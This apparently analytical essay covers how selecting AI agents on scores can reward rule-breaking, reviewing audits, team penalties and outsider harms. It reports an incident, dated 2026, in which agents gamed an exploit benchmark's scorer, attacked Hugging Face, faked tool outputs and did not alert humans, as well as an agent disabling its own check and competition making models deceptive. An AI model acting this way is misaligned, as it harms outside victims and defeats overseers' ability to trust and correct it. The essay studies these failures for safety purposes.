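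There is less evidence on fresh audits, which replace a check before agents have had long to adapt to it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* lets evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score. The objective stays fixed for a period and then can change, so an agent that has adapted to one evaluator may lose its advantage under the next. The resulting coding agents beat a comparison system on two benchmarks, but these measure coding ability, not compliance. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), the researchers regard the work as preliminary and say it needs longer searches. Evolving evaluators also need protection, because a developer who selects them for giving agents high scores would end up with lenient evaluators.

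An audit is more useful if the developer knows how much it misses. Yu and colleagues designed a way to estimate this for a language model that reviews changes for overfitting (fitting an agent too closely to its test tasks). They take real agents, plant one known fault in a copy of each, and have the model review both versions without labels. They also plant harmless changes that look suspicious, to test for false alarms. The reviewer isn't shown the failures that prompted a change, because a model with that information could justify almost any edit. A developer could plant rule violations in the same way to estimate *d*, but the estimate would cover only violations someone had thought of.

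The best-supported remedy is to keep some measures out of selection. AgentBreeder's search did not use its helpfulness test, so the test could expose scaffolds that refused too much. Jiang and colleagues also set aside several measures, including how often attacks on the agent succeeded. With Qwen3, attacks in a separate set of office-style tasks succeeded 9.4 per cent of the time at first and never with MOAE, so the improvement extended beyond the safety score that guided the search. However, there were only 64 cases, and attack success is closely related to the safety score, so this is a fairly easy test to pass.

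A measure stays independent only while the developer doesn't use it to select agents. Suppose a final audit catches 90 per cent of bad agents, and the developer repeats the search until an agent passes. If every search produces a bad agent, one will pass after ten searches on average. A developer who acts on an audit therefore needs a second audit that wasn't used in the decision.

People can also read the changes. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain-language account of a system the company helped develop, reports that the researchers caught the disabled check because the archive records every modification. Reading changes works when they are short and the code is readable, but it would be much harder for changes to a model's weights or for thousands of agents.

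### Who gains from hiding a breach?

The level at which a developer scores compliance determines who pays when a check finds a breach, and therefore who benefits if it doesn't.

If the penalty falls on the individual agent, only the rule-breaker gains from hiding the breach. Team-mates competing with it for places in the next round gain if it is caught, so selection can favour reporting, but it can also favour making false accusations or leaving evidence that points to someone else. Individual penalties also require the developer to know which agent broke the rule, which is another form of the credit assignment problem.

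If the penalty falls on the team, every member has a reason to prevent a breach but also to conceal one that has already happened. For example, if a breach gains the team 10 points but has a 50 per cent chance of being detected and penalised by 40, the team loses 10 points on average, so its members do better by preventing it. Once the breach has happened, reporting it loses the team 40 points for certain, while staying silent loses 20 on average. In a team of four that shares the score equally, silence leaves each member 5 points better off on average.

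A lower penalty for breaches that the team reports itself could remove this incentive. It would have to be more than *g*, so that a team doesn't gain by breaking the rule and then reporting it, and less than *dL*, the expected penalty for staying silent. Here that means between 10 and 20 points. If agents became better at hiding breaches and detection fell to 20 per cent, *dL* would be only 8 and no penalty could meet both conditions. Leniency can therefore encourage reporting only where detection is already good enough to deter the breach.

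If the whole system is penalised for a breach, any agents that monitor it for breaches are also penalised when they report one. A developer who compares versions of the system using their own reports would then favour the version whose monitors report least. Scoring the monitors separately, on how many planted breaches they find, would avoid this. The agents that Zarov and colleagues trained on one collective reward became less willing to report wrongdoing to outsiders, though rewarding them collectively may not have been the cause.

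Scoring a whole team also makes it harder to see how the team achieved its result. A scaffold can pass a safety test because all its agents behave well, or because the last one filters out unsafe output from the others. Rosser and Foerster treated each scaffold as a black box and say that tracing the individual agents could reveal risks their tests don't detect.

None of AgentBreeder, Harmony Harness and MOAE varied the level at which compliance was scored, so the effect of that level on concealment is untested. A researcher could run the same search three times, penalizing the agent for breaches in one run, the team in another and the system in the third. Planting the same breaches in each population every few generations would show whether team-mates still report them.

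## When a group gains by breaking rules that protect outsiders

Selecting whole teams on their results favours whatever raises those results. That includes members doing their share, but it may also include breaking a rule that protects outsiders, as when a purchasing agent buys cheaper toner without the required environmental certificate. The people the certificate protects are outside the company, so their losses don't affect which agents the company keeps.

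### A cost that no team's score contains

The Price equation example had two teams of ten, one with eight contributors and the other with two. With a multiplier *k* of 3, each contribution raises its own team's total by 2. Suppose each contribution also does 4 units of harm to people outside both teams, because the joint project pollutes their river. A rule protecting these people would forbid contributing. The amounts below are averages per agent.

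| Population | Contributors | Payoff | Outsiders' loss | Payoff minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| After selecting individuals within each team | 41% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| After copying whole teams by average score | 59% | 2.2 | 2.4 | −0.2 |

Copying whole teams makes the population more cooperative and better rewarded, but it also does the most damage to outsiders. Selecting individuals reduces the damage, but only because more agents leave the work to their team-mates. If outsiders lost 40 units per contribution instead of 4, the same share of agents would contribute, because the loss doesn't count towards any agent's or team's fitness.

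Harming a rival team gives a team an advantage in selection. If each contribution takes 1 unit from the other team and nothing from anyone else, the two teams average 2.4 and 0.6. Copying the teams in proportion to these scores raises the share of contributors to 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent when the rival is unharmed. A developer who ranks teams against each other therefore rewards them for damaging their competitors, even if unintentionally.

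### Altruism joined to hostility

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed that helpfulness within groups and hostility between groups evolved together in early humans. They used "parochial altruism" to mean hostile acts towards other groups that leave the individual worse off but benefit fellow members.

Their simulation has 20 groups of 26 people. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. An altruist pays 0.01 to produce 0.02 for the whole group to share. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, up to 0.026, and a parochial person gains nothing. Altruism and parochialism both therefore lower a person's payoff compared with other members of the group. War can reverse this disadvantage:

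1. In each generation, every group meets another. The more parochial members either group has, the likelier the meeting is to be hostile.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, who are the only people willing to fight.
3. War kills 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides. A defeated group also loses a fraction of its survivors equal to 2.5 times that difference.
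4. Children of the winners fill the empty places.

For example, if the groups' shares of fighters differ by 20 percentage points, one hostile meeting in five leads to war, and a defeat kills half of the losing group's members who survived the fighting.

The population in Choi and Bowles's simulation spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, 4 per cent of people are parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of people are parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings are hostile. Parochial altruists lower their own expected number of children by fighting, but their groups tend to fight groups with fewer parochial altruists, so the benefits of winning go mostly to other parochial altruists. Choi and Bowles conclude that neither altruism nor parochialism would have survived alone.

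They acknowledge that they have no evidence that genes for these traits exist, and that teaching can redirect or override parochialism in people. Larger groups and more migration also weaken the effect, because groups then differ less from each other.

Another objection is that the model gives altruism few ways to spread other than war. Choi and Bowles keep group size fixed, so a cooperative group can expand only by conquest, and they assume that only altruists fight. They left out other routes to make the role of war clearer. They note that this setting is unfavourable to altruism, but it also made war necessary for altruism to spread. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, where cooperative groups grow faster and split, helping spreads without any hostility. So group selection can favour altruism without hostility, even though the two can support each other.

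A training program that replaces a weak team with copies of a strong one works much like conquest in this model. Hostility helps a team only if the team can affect its rivals' scores. A developer can therefore remove the incentive for hostility by running competing teams in separate environments, but this doesn't protect people outside the competition.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

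OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 of these agents shared a message board, and about 700 of those 1,200 attacked Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

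The specified flaw can't be used to retrieve the flag in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's programs. The board began when an agent with one of these impossible tasks asked for ideas by writing messages as folder names in a package store that other agents could read. Within hours, agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. Most didn't rely on this, because they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

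Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. They often recognised that it was outside their instructions. One noted this in its reasoning and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

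The agents took the board's own rules more seriously. They developed conventions such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering with shared work. One agent found email credentials on a hacked machine and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. A different agent concluded that it could examine some stolen credentials because the board had no HOLD on them. The agents did not always obey the board, but they could follow their group's rules while breaking those that protected people outside it.

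Some agents also risked or gave up their own task to help the others:

- Agents close to submitting their answers set up "trip-wires", scripts that would send the board information about the scorer after they had stopped running. A fault in the script could fail the agent's own task, and the agent would never see the information.
- One agent agreed to disable its own target program, to test whether a modified version would replace it. The agent that authorised the experiment told it to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".
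- An agent whose name began with EARLY still had a very large budget. Others urged it to end its run for an experiment on the scorer, and it agreed, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to nothing. METR couldn't determine how the experiment went.
- An agent called KAM1196A tried to delay a similar experiment. Another pressed it to keep its promise because the information could "save hundreds", and it apparently decided to go ahead.

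The agents making these sacrifices often thought they had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and many volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the computed flag. That belief was probably wrong, since a computed flag would have passed. The agent that invented the trip-wire removed its own trip-wire minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

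Most agents also had something to gain from the common project. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 sought access to the scorer or information about it, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective. A language model assigned these overlapping categories, and no human checked them in detail. METR noticed no free-riding, though agents preferred work that helped with their own tasks.

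The incident shows agents cooperating to break rules, with real victims, unlike the "collusion" among eight agents in Han and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't show that selection on group results caused the cooperation. METR's remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they acted on requests from the board, but METR doesn't report whether that training rewarded individuals or teams. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one model, so they may have reached similar conclusions because they reasoned alike. A developer could separate these explanations by training the same model on individual reward in one run and team reward in another, then giving both versions impossible tasks and a way to communicate.

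The investigation had other limits. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the attacking agents ran on that model. METR found that the model often adopted the attackers' point of view. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had restricted the questions and could redact the answers. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

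### Products that compete for an audience

A company whose employees cooperate with each other can still do well by misleading its customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win customers, voters or readers makes it less honest, even when it is instructed to stay truthful.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, election candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. After training, GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for false or harmful content.

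The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and type of falsehood | Model | Gain in win rate | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
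| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate.

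The abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it was by pairing a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, though these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0 per cent is also a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of messages.

The falsehoods that GPT-4o flagged also can't explain most of the models' success. Even if every flagged sales pitch from the trained Llama had won, and half would have won otherwise, those pitches would account for only 1.3 points of its 5.9-point gain in win rate. A company could probably discard the flagged pitches and keep most of the gain. The gain also appeared with human participants, who chose the trained Llama's product description as the one more likely to make them buy in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

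With Qwen, misrepresentation rose by 40 per cent in relative terms while sales hardly changed, so some of the increase may come from the extra training itself rather than the audience's preferences. Training a model on randomly picked messages would help to show how much of the increase comes from training alone, as random selection did in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

The study covers one pass of training, not many generations of competing firms, but it still shows how a seller's score can leave out the buyer's loss. The simulated customers chose the messages, but they could not penalise a claim they didn't recognise as false. El and Zou note that the public usually bears such losses, while the organisations responsible pay only if a court or regulator finds them liable.

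### Wild evolution or breeding?

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI, and his argument depends partly on "side-constraints", the limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent told "never break the law" can do, and more. It may seldom use the extra options, but it does better when breaking the law would help it and go unnoticed. Companies whose agents have weaker constraints then gain an advantage over the rest, and others copy their designs.

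*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build a more capable but less understandable successor would be selfish, and so would a team of agents that shared everything among themselves and deceived everyone else. Cooperation among AIs therefore doesn't resolve Hendrycks's concern, which is how they treat humans, a separate species.

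In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection, but they regard these as a minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they hold that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest biological cases, parents pass traits to offspring through many small, undirected changes. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from unrelated systems, replace whole designs at once, and have some idea in advance of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison, because breeders can select for obedience and against aggression. In a talk, *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, Boudry gives the example of dogs and argues that even a highly competitive AI race is unlikely to make AIs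 selfish.

Earlier sections show that breeders have real control, but only over what they measure. When Muir selected hens by the cage, they killed each other much less often within a few generations. Other breeders, just as intelligent and foresighted, selected hens for their individual egg counts, and those hens pulled out each other's feathers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers also set its score deliberately, and an agent reached the top by disabling a check. Misrepresentation rose in El and Zou's models, which did not evolve in the wild. Human direction doesn't prevent undesirable traits if they help an agent score well and nobody screens for them.

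Domestication also makes an animal useful to its owner, but not necessarily safe for strangers. People have bred dogs to guard property, for example. A company might likewise select agents that obey it completely, even when it asks them to mislead its rivals' customers. Such agents would fit Boudry and Friederich's description of docility without protecting outsiders.

Hendrycks's argument also has a gap. Having more options never hurts an agent that uses them well, unless others treat it differently for having them, as customers, insurers and regulators may. If they can tell which agents would break the law, they can refuse to buy or license them, and stricter agents may spread. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies that developed in competitive markets. Aviation is a favourable comparison, because a crash is hard to hide and kills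 the airline's own customers. Market pressure is much weaker when the victims are strangers to the buyer or never find out what harmed them.

Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that superintelligent AIs that "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could gravely endanger human societies. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as much as in biology. The two sides disagree about how close the danger is. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the computer scientist Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Their *Evolvable AI* suggests that evolvable systems may emerge soon.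 Boudry said they overstated how close the danger is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to delay precautions.

Competition between firms falls between these scenarios. Each firm breeds its own agents, but no one sets the criterion by which firms succeed. A firm that selects carefully for honesty can still lose business to one that doesn't. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For outsiders, a useful measure would be how much an agent's spread depends on the people its conduct harms.

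### Putting outsiders' losses into the score

Selecting at the level of the whole system doesn't automatically protect outsiders. A score that adds up every team's payoff includes the harm that teams do to each other, but it leaves out the harm to the people by the polluted river, who belong to no team. Someone has to decide whose losses count and include those losses in the score.

In the river example, suppose a developer charges each team for the share *m* of its damage that the developer can measure. A contribution adds *k* − 1 to the team's total and costs outsiders *h*, so selection between teams stops favouring it when

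*mh* > *k* − 1.

With *k* = 3 and *h* = 4, the developer has to measure more than half the damage for selection to favour the less harmful team. If the developer measures all of it, the team with eight contributors averages −0.6 and the other team averages 0.6. If the developer measures only 40 per cent, each contribution still adds 0.4 to the team's score. Selection can also reduce the measured share, *m*, just as it can reduce the chance that a check catches a breach, because teams whose damage is hard to see score better.

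The measurement therefore has to come from evidence the agents don't control. In the Hugging Face case, agents had faked the recorded output of tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, though only in small tests. Hugging Face's own logs would be a better record of the damage. Dividing responsibility for that damage among 700 agents would be harder, since one found the credentials, another ran the first code on the company's servers, and others only passed messages along. Penalizing the whole group would avoid that problem but give every member a reason to conceal the attack.

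Some harms should not be weighed against gains. If a developer subtracted the harm of the break-in from the agents' results, a cheat that worked on thousands of tasks could still produce a net gain. A gate that rejects any agent found breaking into an outside system would prevent this trade-off, provided it caught enough of them. For sales pitches, a gate might cost a company little, because GPT-4o flagged few of the trained models' messages.

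If protecting outsiders is expensive, a company that deducts their losses from its agents' scores will fall behind competitors that ignore those losses, so one company's good accounting isn't enough. El and Zou call for incentives that make those who deploy AI bear its social costs, and Hendrycks calls for regulation and institutions that support cooperation. Either approach would need an authority that can inspect all the competing firms and charge them by the same standard, including for damage that their customers never see.
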